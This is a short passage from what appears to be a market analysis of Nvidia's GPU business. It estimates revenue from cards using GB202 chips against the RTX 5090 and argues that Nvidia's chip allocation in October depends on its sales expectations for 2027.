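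Memory supply, export rules or inflated orders could keep sales far below the maximum of three million cards. But even a tenth of that would bring in $2.9 billion in a year. The RTX 5090 now brings in about the same on the estimate above, but uses far more chips. Nvidia's motive for moving GB202 chips in October therefore depends much more on what it expects to sell in 2027 than on its 2026 accounts.
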